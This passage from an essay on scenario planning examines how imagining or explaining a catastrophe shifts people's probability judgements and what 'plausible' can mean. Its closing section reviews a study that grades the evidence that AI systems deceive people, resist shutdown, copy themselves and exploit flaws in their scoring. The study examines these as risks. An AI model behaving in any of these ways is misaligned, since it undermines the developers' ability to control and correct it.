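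This is a good answer to anyone who thinks improbable disasters never deserve attention. But it depends on at least a rough probability, as the council's decision about the dam did, so it doesn't justify declining to say how unlikely a catastrophe is.

Nordmann also wants a judgement of likelihood, since he thinks people should first ask how credible a promised technology is. Elsewhere he suggests a shortcut: examining the visions that researchers are already receiving funding to pursue. That might work for technologies, which need funded research first, but it would always leave out solar storms.

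His own examples also show how hard it is to tell which futures are incredible. One was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that it was important to consider human-level artificial intelligence by 2050 because nobody could rule it out. The inference is weak, because it applies equally to far-fetched possibilities such as rats gnawing through the country's cables. Even so, few people would now say that Bostrom wasted anyone's attention by raising the subject in 2006.

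Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether attention is scarce in this way for AI risks, in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more throughout. This counts against the idea that one worry pushes out another. It is weaker evidence about ethicists and ministries, because a ministry has to divide a limited budget between risks, while a survey respondent can report being very concerned about both.

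Others defend speculation for what people learn from it. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that it can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise overlook. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, thinks Nordmann takes too narrow a view of how people think about the future. Some try to predict it, but others explore several possible futures or examine a vision of the future for the assumptions behind it. On this view, Nordmann's criticisms are warnings about how to run such exercises, not reasons to stop.

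Defenders of exploration can say that the participants know they are only exploring. Nordmann quotes people who seem to have forgotten this, but a critic can find quotations to illustrate almost any mistake. Experiments are a better way to test whether ordinary people start to expect an event after being told plainly that it is hypothetical.

### Imagining and explaining

Not always, because explaining a hypothetical event can make it seem more likely. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, trace this finding to a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues. Participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and wrote explanations of why a patient might later have done something in particular, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Those who had explained an event thought the patient more likely to do it, even though they knew it was hypothetical.

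Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, found that imagining an event can make people think it more likely, even if they don't explain it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his chances were better than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a successful college football team having a good or a bad season. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game. In both experiments, he also asked some students to explain the event, which made no further difference.

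Thinking a scenario through can give someone a good reason to change her mind. An engineer who works out what a solar storm would do to the grid may notice a weak transformer, and she should then think a blackout more likely if a storm comes. But Carroll's two groups of students had the same evidence about the election. Their predictions diverged only because he had asked them to imagine different results, so at least one group had changed its prediction without a good reason. The engineer would make the same mistake if studying transformers led her to think the storm itself was more likely, since she had learned nothing new about the sun.

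Psychologists have two main explanations. One is the availability heuristic, described by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, by which people judge how likely something is from how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has just explained a Carter victory has reasons for it ready and has none ready for a Ford victory. The other explanation, as Hirt and Markman describe it, comes from Derek Koehler. He suggested in 1991 that a person who explains a hypothesis temporarily assumes it is true and, under that assumption, finds that the evidence fits. She keeps that impression of a good fit after she stops assuming the hypothesis, and it affects her later judgment of how likely the hypothesis is. If Koehler is right, the act of supposing itself causes the error.

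Imagining an event can also affect what people do. In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported that people who imagined winning a contest or being under arrest came to think it more likely to happen to them. They also went door to door in Tempe, Arizona, telling some residents about the benefits of cable television and asking others to imagine enjoying those benefits. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second. This doesn't show that the residents' beliefs changed, since imagining the benefits may simply have made cable television more attractive. Planners who vividly imagine a disaster might similarly be more willing to spend money preparing for it, whatever they would say about its probability.

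Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. Those who tried to imagine the vague symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. Apparently they took the difficulty of imagining the disease as a sign that they wouldn't catch it.

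This matters for catastrophes because some are much easier to picture than others. Most people can imagine a city-wide blackout, but it is harder to imagine a slow loss of trust in a currency, or an event that leaves nobody alive to see its effects. People who picture both kinds in a workshop may come away more worried about the easily pictured kind and less worried about the other, even if they have no evidence about either.

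The effect may be large for very unlikely events, because few people have a feel for the difference between one in ten thousand and one in a million. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder defendant whose DNA matched a sample from the crime. He claimed the match was a coincidence, and the results suggested that jurors gave this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

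### Why a fuller story seems more probable

Scenario writers add causes and details to make their stories easier to understand. Each added detail can only make the whole story less probable, as with the ministry's ten steps, but readers often find the more detailed story more probable.

In their best-known example, from 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda as outspoken, bright and concerned with social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Psychologists call this the conjunction effect.

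Tversky and Kahneman also asked people about catastrophes. One group estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though any flood caused by that earthquake would also count as the flood the first group was asked about. The earthquake gave the second group a cause, which made the flood easier to believe in.

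They got a similar result from 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The typical estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

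Each analyst in Istanbul answered only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. A ministry that commissions one detailed scenario is in the same position, because its staff see the invasion and never have to compare it with the plainer event.

Some psychologists think the Linda experiment shows more about language than about probability. People may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist, and they may reason better about counts out of a hundred than about a single case. Tversky and Kahneman found some support for the second point. When they asked for percentages of men in a health survey, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When they asked how many men out of 100, only 25% made this mistake.

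In 2021 Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues published a large replication of a later study that had tried to settle the dispute. They found the conjunction effect for Linda but not for James, a second invented person, and saw no sign that ambiguous wording explained the Linda result. The effect seems to be real but depends on the story, so added details may not raise the apparent probability of every scenario by the same amount.

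In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described a related problem among specialists. He asked experts on Canada to work through detailed scenarios for the country's future, including some in which Quebec seceded. As they thought about each scenario, they found reasons for it and raised their estimates of its probability. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1. The effect was strongest among the experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were better forecasters overall, but they were readier to take a new scenario seriously.

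Anyone could at least add up the experts' probabilities and see that something had gone wrong. If the experts had described the same futures without numbers, they might have become just as overconfident about each one, and nobody could have checked. People can still form bad expectations when no probability is given, even though they have no bad number to quote.

### Explaining another outcome

The remedy psychologists have studied most is to ask people to explain a different outcome as well. Hirt and Markman tested it in an experiment and analysed answers from 307 students, who read about one successful fire fighter and one unsuccessful one. Each fire fighter had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the records showed no connection between taking risks and success.

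The researchers then asked some students to imagine that a particular relationship existed and write down why it might. Others explained one relationship and then a different one. A control group did mathematics problems. Finally, all the students gave their own opinion on a scale from 1 (risk-takers make much worse fire fighters) to 13 (they make much better ones), with 7 for no relationship. They also estimated the correlation, from −1 to 1.

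| What the students explained | Average rating | Average estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.24 | 0.32 |
| Why risk-takers do worse | 5.87 | −0.17 |
| Why risk-taking makes no difference | 8.10 | 0.29 |
| Why risk-takers do better | 10.12 | 0.65 |
| Two of these relationships, in turn (six groups) | 8.24 to 8.93 | 0.26 to 0.33 |

A few minutes of explaining reversed the sign of the correlation. Explaining a second relationship removed almost all of the effect, even when it wasn't the opposite of the first. Students who explained why risk-takers do better, and then why risk-taking makes no difference, ended up close to the control group. If they had averaged the two explanations, they would have finished well above students who explained why risk-takers do worse and then why risk-taking makes no difference, but the two groups hardly differed. In their written reasons, students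 who had explained two relationships often mentioned one that nobody had asked them to explain, so the second task seems to have started them thinking about alternatives in general.

The remedy only brought the students back to what they would have thought anyway, that risk-takers do somewhat better, though the records gave no support for this. Someone whose expectations were inaccurate before a balanced scenario exercise will presumably still have inaccurate ones afterwards. In their third study, Hirt and Markman also found that the remedy's success depended on how plausible the alternative seemed to people. A ministry that adds an unconvincing scenario in which the storm misses the Earth may therefore get little benefit. The study of the invented disease also suggests that people who struggle to imagine the alternative may conclude that it is unlikely.

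It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts, because Hirt and Markman measured opinions immediately after the second explanation. The original effect can persist. Craig Anderson found in 1983 that people were still more confident in a theory a week after explaining it.

Planners who write several contrasting scenarios are doing something like the second explanation task. This favours using sets of scenarios, provided that they give different answers to the same question. If scenarios of a storm, a cyberattack and a war all end in a long blackout, someone who works through all three gets no practice in explaining why the power might stay on, and may well expect a blackout more than she did after the first.

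### From students to analysts

Most of these participants were undergraduates who gave a quick opinion about something they had little reason to care about. Analysts know more about their subject, work on it for months and have colleagues who disagree with them. They may also have data that keeps their estimates from shifting, such as an actuary's century of flood records. In Carroll's football experiment, imagining a good season did not change the win-loss record students predicted, possibly because they already had a good idea of the team's usual record, though it did affect whether they expected the invitation.

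But people who study unprecedented catastrophes have no such data. When psychologists tested professionals, the analysts in Istanbul made the same kind of error as the students, and Tetlock's specialists overrated the likelihood of futures in their own field. Analysts are probably open to these effects, mainly where they have little other evidence. The experiments don't show how large the effects are after a year of work. In that time an analyst might notice the bias, or she might just rehearse the same story more often.

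A ministry could find out by asking each participant for a private estimate of the storm's probability before and after the exercise. If the estimates rise and the exercise included no evidence about the sun, the supposition has probably affected what people believe. The ministry would not have to publish the estimates or use them to plan.

### Assuming something convenient

People can come to believe in a disaster because they supposed it, but they can also suppose something reassuring, build a plan on it and forget that they only supposed it. Both mistakes may have the same psychological cause, since Hirt and Markman cite an experiment in which people who explained why they might succeed at a set of anagrams became more confident of succeeding.

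AI researchers argued about this in 2022, after Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published an essay recommending "death with dignity". He thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and proposed that people should work to improve the odds of survival, however slightly, without telling themselves that they would probably succeed. Among other things, he attacked a tempting argument:

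1. If my scheme can't work, everyone will die whatever I do.
2. So I lose nothing by assuming that it can work.
3. Therefore I should plan as if it will.

Yudkowsky replied that people rarely stop at one such assumption. When they meet another discouraging fact, they assume that away too, and they don't keep count. Suppose a hospital's plan for a blackout assumes that the roads stay open, that staff can get to work, and that the fuel company honours its contract. If each assumption has a 60% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, all three hold in only about 22% of blackouts. The manager who wrote the plan may remember each assumption as reasonable and never notice how few blackouts the plan covers.

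He also rejected line 1, because someone whose scheme is hopeless could be doing something else. For example, suppose one plan has a 50% chance of success if a convenient assumption holds and no chance otherwise, while another has a 20% chance if it holds and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If the assumption is certain, the first plan is better. But if the assumption has only a 5% chance of being true, the first plan succeeds 2.5% of the time and the second 10.5% of the time. The first is better only if the assumption is more than 25% likely. We can ignore the assumption's likelihood when comparing plans only if all of them would be equally likely to fail without it.

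Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, agreed with most of this but found the slogan depressing. He preferred an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still save her (her "outs") and plays as though she will draw one. He answered the worry that this encourages convenient assumptions by distinguishing unlikely things that are comfortable to assume from things that *have* to go right if anyone is to survive. If every good plan needs several things to go right, it makes sense to work on one of them, even if the others probably won't go right.

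The distinction is good and fits the calculation above. If no hospital can survive a long blackout without diesel deliveries, the manager can work on the deliveries without asking how likely they are to get through. But she has to be right that nothing else would work. One reader objected that card players know their outs because they know what is in the deck, whereas nobody knows this about the future. Someone pursuing the only possibility she can see may wreck another she hasn't noticed. Ladish granted that finding outs is very hard and said he didn't currently know of any. He was working on things he thought an out might require.

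The same reader pointed out that people seldom make the dangerous assumption aloud. They can assume that no one on Earth will think of an approach they've missed just by failing to ask whether someone might. Number theorists guard against this by writing "under the generalised Riemann hypothesis" into the theorem itself, so that anyone who uses the theorem can see what it depends on. The hospital manager could likewise write "if the roads are open" at the top of her plan, so that her successor would know to ask about them.

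## What makes a scenario plausible enough to take seriously?

The energy ministry spent a year on a solar storm and no time on rats gnawing through every cable in the country. Its staff would probably explain that the storm is plausible and the rats aren't. Scenario planners rely heavily on the word "plausible" because it lets them reject a scenario without assigning it a probability. But they use the word in at least four senses, and a scenario can be plausible in one and not in another.

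### Four meanings of one word

In the loosest sense, a story is plausible if it is coherent, meaning that each event makes sense given the ones before it. The ministry's story easily meets this standard. But coherence depends a good deal on the writer's skill, and adding a cause can make even an unlikely story convincing, as with Tversky and Kahneman's flood.

In a stricter sense, a scenario is plausible only if it contradicts nothing known, which is roughly the test Christiano set for his failure stories. Many readers would notice nothing wrong with a story in which the cloud of gas reached the Earth a minute after leaving the sun, but it contradicts physics because the cloud would have to travel faster than light, which takes about eight minutes to make the trip.

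Other people call a scenario plausible only if a known mechanism could produce it. A blackout caused by a solar storm qualifies, because engineers know how a disturbed magnetic field drives currents through long power lines. One such storm blacked out Quebec for about nine hours in March 1989. A scenario in which the sun emits an undiscovered particle that ruins transformers would not qualify, because nobody can say how the particle would work, even though it would be hard to prove that no such particle exists.

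Finally, a story may count as plausible if it is likely enough, given how good the evidence is. *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context* (Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage, 2022) reviews the definitions in use and concludes that plausibility combines likelihood with a judgement of the knowledge behind it. It recommends that analysts state both, giving a range of probabilities and the strength of the supporting knowledge. The ministry might say, for instance, that the chance of a month-long blackout from a solar storm this century is between 1% and 20%, and that it has little knowledge to support even that range.

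The four meanings sort some invented stories differently:

| Cause of a month without power | Coherent? | Contradicts nothing known? | Known mechanism? | Likely enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A solar storm burns out transformers | Yes | Apparently | Yes | Disputed |
| A cloud from the sun arrives within a minute | To most readers | No | No | No |
| Unknown particles from the sun ruin transformers | Yes | Apparently | No | Nobody can say |
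| Rats gnaw through every cable | Yes | Apparently | Yes, for each cable | No |

The rat scenario is surprisingly hard to rule out. Rats do gnaw cables, and no law of nature stops them from gnawing every cable in the same week. The ministry can dismiss the scenario only because millions of rats would have to do this at once for no reason, which is hard to describe as anything except very improbable.

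### Possible, impossible and undecided

People often make mistakes about what is possible before they ask what is likely. In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2016) collected a dozen errors in reasoning from scenarios, several of which come from treating "possible" and "impossible" as the only two verdicts. In an earlier article, Betz counted something as seriously possible if it is consistent with everything known at the time. Someone may have shown that a hypothesis meets this standard, shown that it fails, or stated the hypothesis without showing either.

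A nine-hour blackout is certainly possible, because Quebec had one. The cloud that outruns light is impossible. Whether the month-long blackout is possible is probably still undecided. Each stage looks possible, but nobody has checked the whole story against everything known about grids, factories and spare parts.

Treating a hypothesis as impossible when it has been shown to be neither possible nor impossible is a mistake. In 2001 the IPCC based its range for future sea-level rise entirely on climate models that left out an important cause, the melting of the polar ice sheets. The range therefore covered only the rises those models had shown to be possible. Readers who concluded that a higher rise was impossible were relying on models that omitted the melting ice sheets.

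Betz finds a subtler version of the mistake in the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that it would create tiny black holes that would survive and swallow the Earth. Its safety assessors argued that no consistent physical theory allows such black holes to be stable and take in matter. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe but points out that this argument covers only the theories physicists have thought of. The assessors also argued that cosmic rays have struck dense stars at higher energies for billions of years, and the stars are still there. This second argument doesn't require a complete list of theories, though it still depends on some physics about what a black hole would do inside a star.

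People also declare things possible too quickly. A computer model may produce a scenario because its assumptions are false. The frictionless calculation, for instance, has a block sliding down a 1-degree slope where a real block might never move. Betz argues that a model shows that a scenario is possible only if the model's assumptions, taken together, are consistent with what we know. He doubts that climate, energy or economic models meet this condition. If he is right, few of the scenarios that governments use have been shown to be possible.

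This makes it difficult to follow the common advice to prepare for the worst case. The worst outcome shown to be possible may be far too mild, as the sea-level range was, while the worst that nobody has ruled out may be too extreme for any ministry to prepare for. Betz's *What's the worst case?* argues for distinguishing several kinds of possibility when telling people about an uncertain future. Engineers might report that a nine-hour blackout has happened, that a ten-year one would contradict what they know about building transformers, and that they can't yet say whether blackouts of lengths in between are possible. Betz once struggled to decide which kind should guide policy and now thinks that all of them should.

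But a ministry still has to choose among the undecided cases. The philosopher Joel Katzav proposes sometimes ranking possibilities by how remote they are instead of giving them probabilities. The undiscovered particle seems more remote than the burnt-out transformers because more would have to be different from what we know. It is less clear that anyone could rank the storm against a cyberattack this way. A ranking also needs a definition of "remote" other than "improbable", which two theories from economists and statisticians could supply.

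### Shackle's potential surprise

The English economist G. L. S. Shackle, who wrote about business decisions from the 1940s on, thought that people facing an unprecedented choice should ask how much each outcome would surprise them. Derbyshire (2026) argues in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* that risk analysts should adopt this idea. A person imagines that an outcome has occurred while she still sees the world as she does now. She then rates her surprise on a scale from zero, if little would prevent the outcome, to a maximum of, say, 10, if it would astonish her completely.

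Suppose the official asks what will cause the country's next week-long blackout. She might answer like this:

| Cause | Potential surprise |
|---|---|
| Ageing equipment | 0 |
| Cyberattack | 0 |
| Ice on the power lines | 0 |
| Solar storm | 3 |
| Rats | 10 |
| Something not on this list | 0 |

Only one of these rival answers can be the main cause, yet four of them have a surprise of zero. This is consistent, because a score of zero means that she sees no serious obstacle to an answer, and the lack of an obstacle to a cyberattack doesn't create one for ice. But she couldn't give all four the highest probability, because the probabilities of rival answers can't add up to more than 1.

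Probability and surprise also combine differently. To find the probability that "a cyberattack or a solar storm" was the main cause, she would add the two probabilities. The surprise of the combination is the smaller of the two scores, which here is the cyberattack's zero, because a cyberattack alone would make it true. In Shackle's theory, at least one answer in a complete list must have a surprise of zero, since something on the list has to happen and she can't rationally be surprised by all of it.

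Derbyshire's main argument for the theory concerns the last line of the table. Risk analysts know their lists of scenarios are incomplete, and some add an entry for everything they haven't thought of. If they use probabilities, they must assign one to this entry. Suppose the official gives the solar storm 9% and "something else" 10%. A colleague then thinks of new causes that deserve 20% between them, and the official still wants to keep 10% for whatever remains. That leaves 70% for the five original causes, down from 90%. If she scales them all down proportionally, the storm falls to 7%, although she has learned nothing new about solar storms. With surprise scores, she could add the new causes without changing the other scores.

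People are also likely to give "something else" too low a probability. For example, their estimate of the chance that they will be late tomorrow tends to be lower than the sum of their estimates for being late because of oversleeping, heavy traffic and so on. Giving a possible outcome no probability at all causes a worse problem. In an example Derbyshire retells, a woman is estimating the share of red balls in an urn that she believes holds only red and black ones when she draws a yellow one. The usual rule for updating probabilities can't raise a probability of zero, so she has to start again with a new list of outcomes.

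A defender of probability can answer much of this. The storm's share of blackouts *should* fall if other causes turn out to be more common than the official thought. But its chance of occurring next year need not change, because a storm and a cyberattack can both happen in one year. Derbyshire concedes that someone can judge the probability of a single event without comparing it with a list of alternatives. He replies that they would still be concentrating on what they know, whereas Shackle wanted people to imagine outcomes they had missed.

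That is good advice for someone drawing up a list, but surprise scores are less useful once the list exists. The official would be no more surprised by a cyberattack than by ice, even if ice caused ten times as many blackouts. The scores also don't refer to bets or frequencies, so it is hard to tell whether her 3 means the same as a colleague's, or whether either score was right.

### Belief and plausibility on a die

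Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, gives "plausibility" an exact meaning and ties it to evidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains the theory with a six-sided die. You have seen one face with a star and two blank faces, and you don't know what is on the other three.

1. Give each face a weight of 1/6, since the roll is fair.
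2. Add up the weight that guarantees a star. Only one face does, so your *belief* in a star is 1/6.
3. Add up the weight that rules a star out. Two faces do, so your belief in "no star" is 2/6.
4. Subtract that from 1. The *plausibility* of a star is 1 − 2/6 = 4/6.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is the weight of the three unknown faces, so it measures your ignorance. In ordinary probability theory, a 1/6 chance of a star would mean a 5/6 chance of no star. Here the belief in a star and the belief in no star add up to only 3/6. If you turn over a hidden face and find it blank, the plausibility of a star falls to 3/6 and the belief stays at 1/6. Once you have seen all six faces, belief and plausibility both equal the ordinary probability. If someone insisted on a single probability while three faces are still hidden, you might say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star.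 That assumes the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, and you have no evidence that they do.

Lohn wants people to ask for these extra numbers when experts disagree about catastrophes. In one study, a group worried about AI put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 25%. An expert might give that figure because she has strong evidence, a quarter of it pointing to extinction and the rest against. Or she might have almost no evidence, with a weight of 0.001 for extinction, 0.003 against and 0.996 unassigned. Extinction has a quarter of the assigned weight in both cases, but its plausibility, which is all the weight not assigned against it, is 0.25 in the first and 0.997 in the second.

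The second figure is not enough on its own to choose scenarios. If you know nothing about a hypothesis, your belief in it is 0 and its plausibility is 1, so the undiscovered particle from the sun would score higher than a storm that engineers had studied and partly ruled out. In this theory, "plausible" means only that there is little evidence against something, so a planner would have to look at the belief as well.

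The theory also has a rule for combining evidence from different sources. In Lohn's example, Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of a murder. That gives you a belief of 0.8 in his guilt and a belief of 0 in his innocence, because if she is unreliable she has told you nothing either way. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If only one person did it, the witnesses can't both be reliable, and the other combinations have these weights:

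- Only Mrs Peacock is reliable: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20
- Only Miss Scarlett is reliable: 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15
- Neither is reliable: 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05

Dempster's rule discards the impossible combination and scales up the others to total 1. Your belief in Mustard's guilt is then 0.20/0.40, or 0.5, and its plausibility is 0.625.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that this rule can give badly wrong results when sources disagree strongly. Suppose one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%, while another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. They agree only on the tumour, so the rule eliminates the other diagnoses and raises belief in the tumour to 100%. Defenders of the theory blame the inputs, because neither doctor allowed for being mistaken. If we allow a 10% chance that each is unreliable, belief in the tumour drops to about 1%. This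 repair works, but it isn't very reassuring that the result depends so much on a guess about reliability, and experts on catastrophes often disagree as sharply as these doctors. Lohn himself warns that with conflicting evidence we can't always read belief and plausibility as lower and upper limits on a probability.

### Is plausibility a rough probability under another name?

Many risk analysts suspect that planners who talk about plausibility are estimating probabilities without admitting it. The rat story is a good argument for this view, because the ministry rejects it even though it fails only the test of likelihood. And if plausibility is really a probability, calling it something else makes it harder to catch errors like those of Tetlock's experts, whose probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%.

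Experimental evidence also suggests that people use "plausible" and "probable" alike. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) studied a popular method in which planners build scenarios around the two most extreme outcomes that are still plausible. The method's supporters say that "plausible" frees people to consider more extreme futures than "probable" would. In a simulated exercise about either further waves of coronavirus in Britain or the British housing market, the researchers asked some participants for extreme values that were still "probable", some for values that were still "plausible", and others for "surprising" ones.

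The values for "probable" and "plausible" did not differ significantly, and participants in a follow-up also interpreted the two words similarly. Participants asked for surprising values gave more extreme ones. Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that planners should go beyond probability and plausibility and ask for surprises directly.

The finding is evidence against the idea that changing the word will change how people think. It doesn't show that the concepts are the same, because participants may use loosely a word that specialists define carefully. It also doesn't show that the surprising values were better. People asked for surprises will presumably supply them, and a ministry that collected a hundred surprising scenarios would still have to decide which to study.

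Those who think plausibility differs from probability can point to a lottery in which a million people each hold one ticket. Mrs Jones has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, but nobody would call her win implausible, because somebody has to win and it could as easily be her as anyone else. If a newspaper reported that her cat had filled in the winning numbers, people would want an explanation, whatever the odds. The philosopher Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, uses a related idea to decide which risks may be ignored. On his approach, roughly, we may ignore a possibility when it is abnormal enough, meaning that it would need a great deal of explanation if it happened, rather than when its probability falls below some threshold.

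Plausibility can also depend on how much evidence there is. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) compares a statistician who has tossed a coin a hundred times with a pundit discussing a match between two obscure teams that have never met. Both say the odds are even. It makes sense to have more confidence in the statistician's answer, but the probability alone doesn't show this difference.

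A critic can accept this and say that the pundit should give a range, perhaps from 20% to 80%. The same reply works well for the die. The true chance of a star could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6, depending on the hidden faces, and those two bounds are the belief and the plausibility. In simple cases like this, the supposed alternative to probability is a range of probabilities. Shackle's measure is harder to restate this way, because it can give four rivals the same score as a certainty, and no set of probabilities can do that. Its scores are therefore not just renamed probabilities, but for the same reason they can't do everything that probabilities do.

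The objection therefore holds for only some meanings of "plausible". An engineer can work out whether a story contradicts physics, or whether currents can melt a transformer, without any view about how often storms occur. But too many stories pass these tests, including the one about the rats. When planners reject a story that has passed, they are nearly always judging its likelihood, as Glette-Iversen and colleagues recognise in their definition. That judgement can be very rough. To dismiss the rats, the staff need only think their chance is below one in a billion, and they can be confident of that without knowing whether the storm's chance is 1% or 20%.

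### Where to draw the line

A ministry that rejects unlikely scenarios needs some idea of how unlikely is too unlikely. Lawyers and philosophers face this problem with the precautionary principle. One common version says that governments may act against serious harm before the science is settled. Without a lower limit, the principle would justify precautions against anything. Hopster (2021) therefore argues in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* that any sensible version must say when the evidence is good enough to count a harm as a real possibility. Critics reply that the principle's defenders have never made clear whether it applies only where there are no probabilities, or also where there are probabilities that nobody trusts much.

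A numerical limit has its own drawback, because it can exclude causes that are each rare but together pose a significant risk. Suppose the ministry ignores any cause of a long blackout with a yearly chance below 1 in 5,000. If there are a hundred unrelated causes, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, it will ignore them all, although together they produce a long blackout about once a century. The ministry can avoid this by grouping scenarios that have the same effect before it applies the limit, but it can only group scenarios it has thought of.

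Passing the test also doesn't justify planning for that scenario alone. Betz describes a 2015 German audit of the money energy companies had set aside to dismantle nuclear power stations. The auditor estimated that the work would cost between €29.9 billion and €77.4 billion, and the companies had €38.3 billion. The economy minister concluded that the reserves were sufficient, which is true only if the cost falls toward the low end of that range.

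Betz thinks it is also wrong to plan as though the most plausible scenario were certain. The hospital manager would have made this mistake if she had planned only for a short blackout because she thought it more likely than a long one. She would have kept the whole hospital running, which was the worse plan once she considered both possibilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, includes plausibility among the conditions for deciding which dangerous capabilities the company tracks closely. A risk is plausible if the company can identify a causal pathway by which the capability could lead to severe harm. This is the "known mechanism" meaning, and it requires no estimate of how likely the pathway is. Many risks would pass this test alone, so the framework adds other conditions, for example that the company can measure the capability and that the harm would be severe.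 Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so a later version may word the test differently.

### Grading the evidence for loss of control

Researchers who study AI catastrophes have mostly described scenarios without saying how plausible they are. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say there are few methods for assigning probabilities to these scenarios or comparing their importance, which makes it hard to decide what to work on first. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They also complain that researchers seldom examine the assumptions that make these scenarios seem plausible.

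Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, tried to do this systematically for one scenario. In it, an AI system seeks power and its developers can no longer reliably predict or steer it. They listed eight properties that such a system would draw on, chose 19 studies that tested for them, and graded each study on three questions:

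- Did it really measure the property, and not something similar?
- Did it cover the whole of the property?
- Would the result hold outside the laboratory?

Three of the researchers answered each question separately with "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote. One "insufficient" made a finding *speculative*. Mostly "caution" made it *weakly plausible* if it supported the property and *weakly implausible* if it counted against it. Two or more "reasonable" answers, with no "insufficient", would make it *highly* plausible or implausible. They then combined the findings on each property:

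| Property of the AI system | Findings for | Findings against | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out plans by itself | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Copies itself and keeps the copies running | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Learns a goal that fits the intended one only in training | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Changes people's minds | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Exploits flaws in how developers score it | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
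| Resists being shut down | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Understands what it is and what situation it is in | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Deceives people to get something | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

A property with three findings on each side comes out as implausible because of how those findings scored. One of the findings against it was the only one of the 25 to get two "reasonable" answers, and one of those in favour was only speculative. This judgement is fragile, though, because stricter scoring would make the property highly implausible and more generous scoring could make it weakly plausible.

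Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control to be weakly plausible overall. They stress that this rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability, so a weakly plausible event may still be likely. The evidence is weak mostly because the experiments were artificial. Researchers often told a system to pursue a goal at all costs, or gave it a choice between being shut down and doing harm, and nobody knows how well the results carry over to ordinary use.

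The grades let anyone who disagrees see which answer to dispute. But they measure how well a hazard has been studied as much as how dangerous it is, so a real hazard that nobody had studied well would get the same "speculative" grade as an imaginary one. The overall verdict is also hard to reconcile with the table. Uuk and colleagues describe the eight properties as necessary for loss of control, and if a system needs all eight, the scenario can be no more plausible than the least plausible of them. They avoid this conclusion by declining to combine the properties, arguing that no tested model describes how they fit together. Their verdict therefore summarises eight separate bodies of evidence and does not assess the scenario as a whole.

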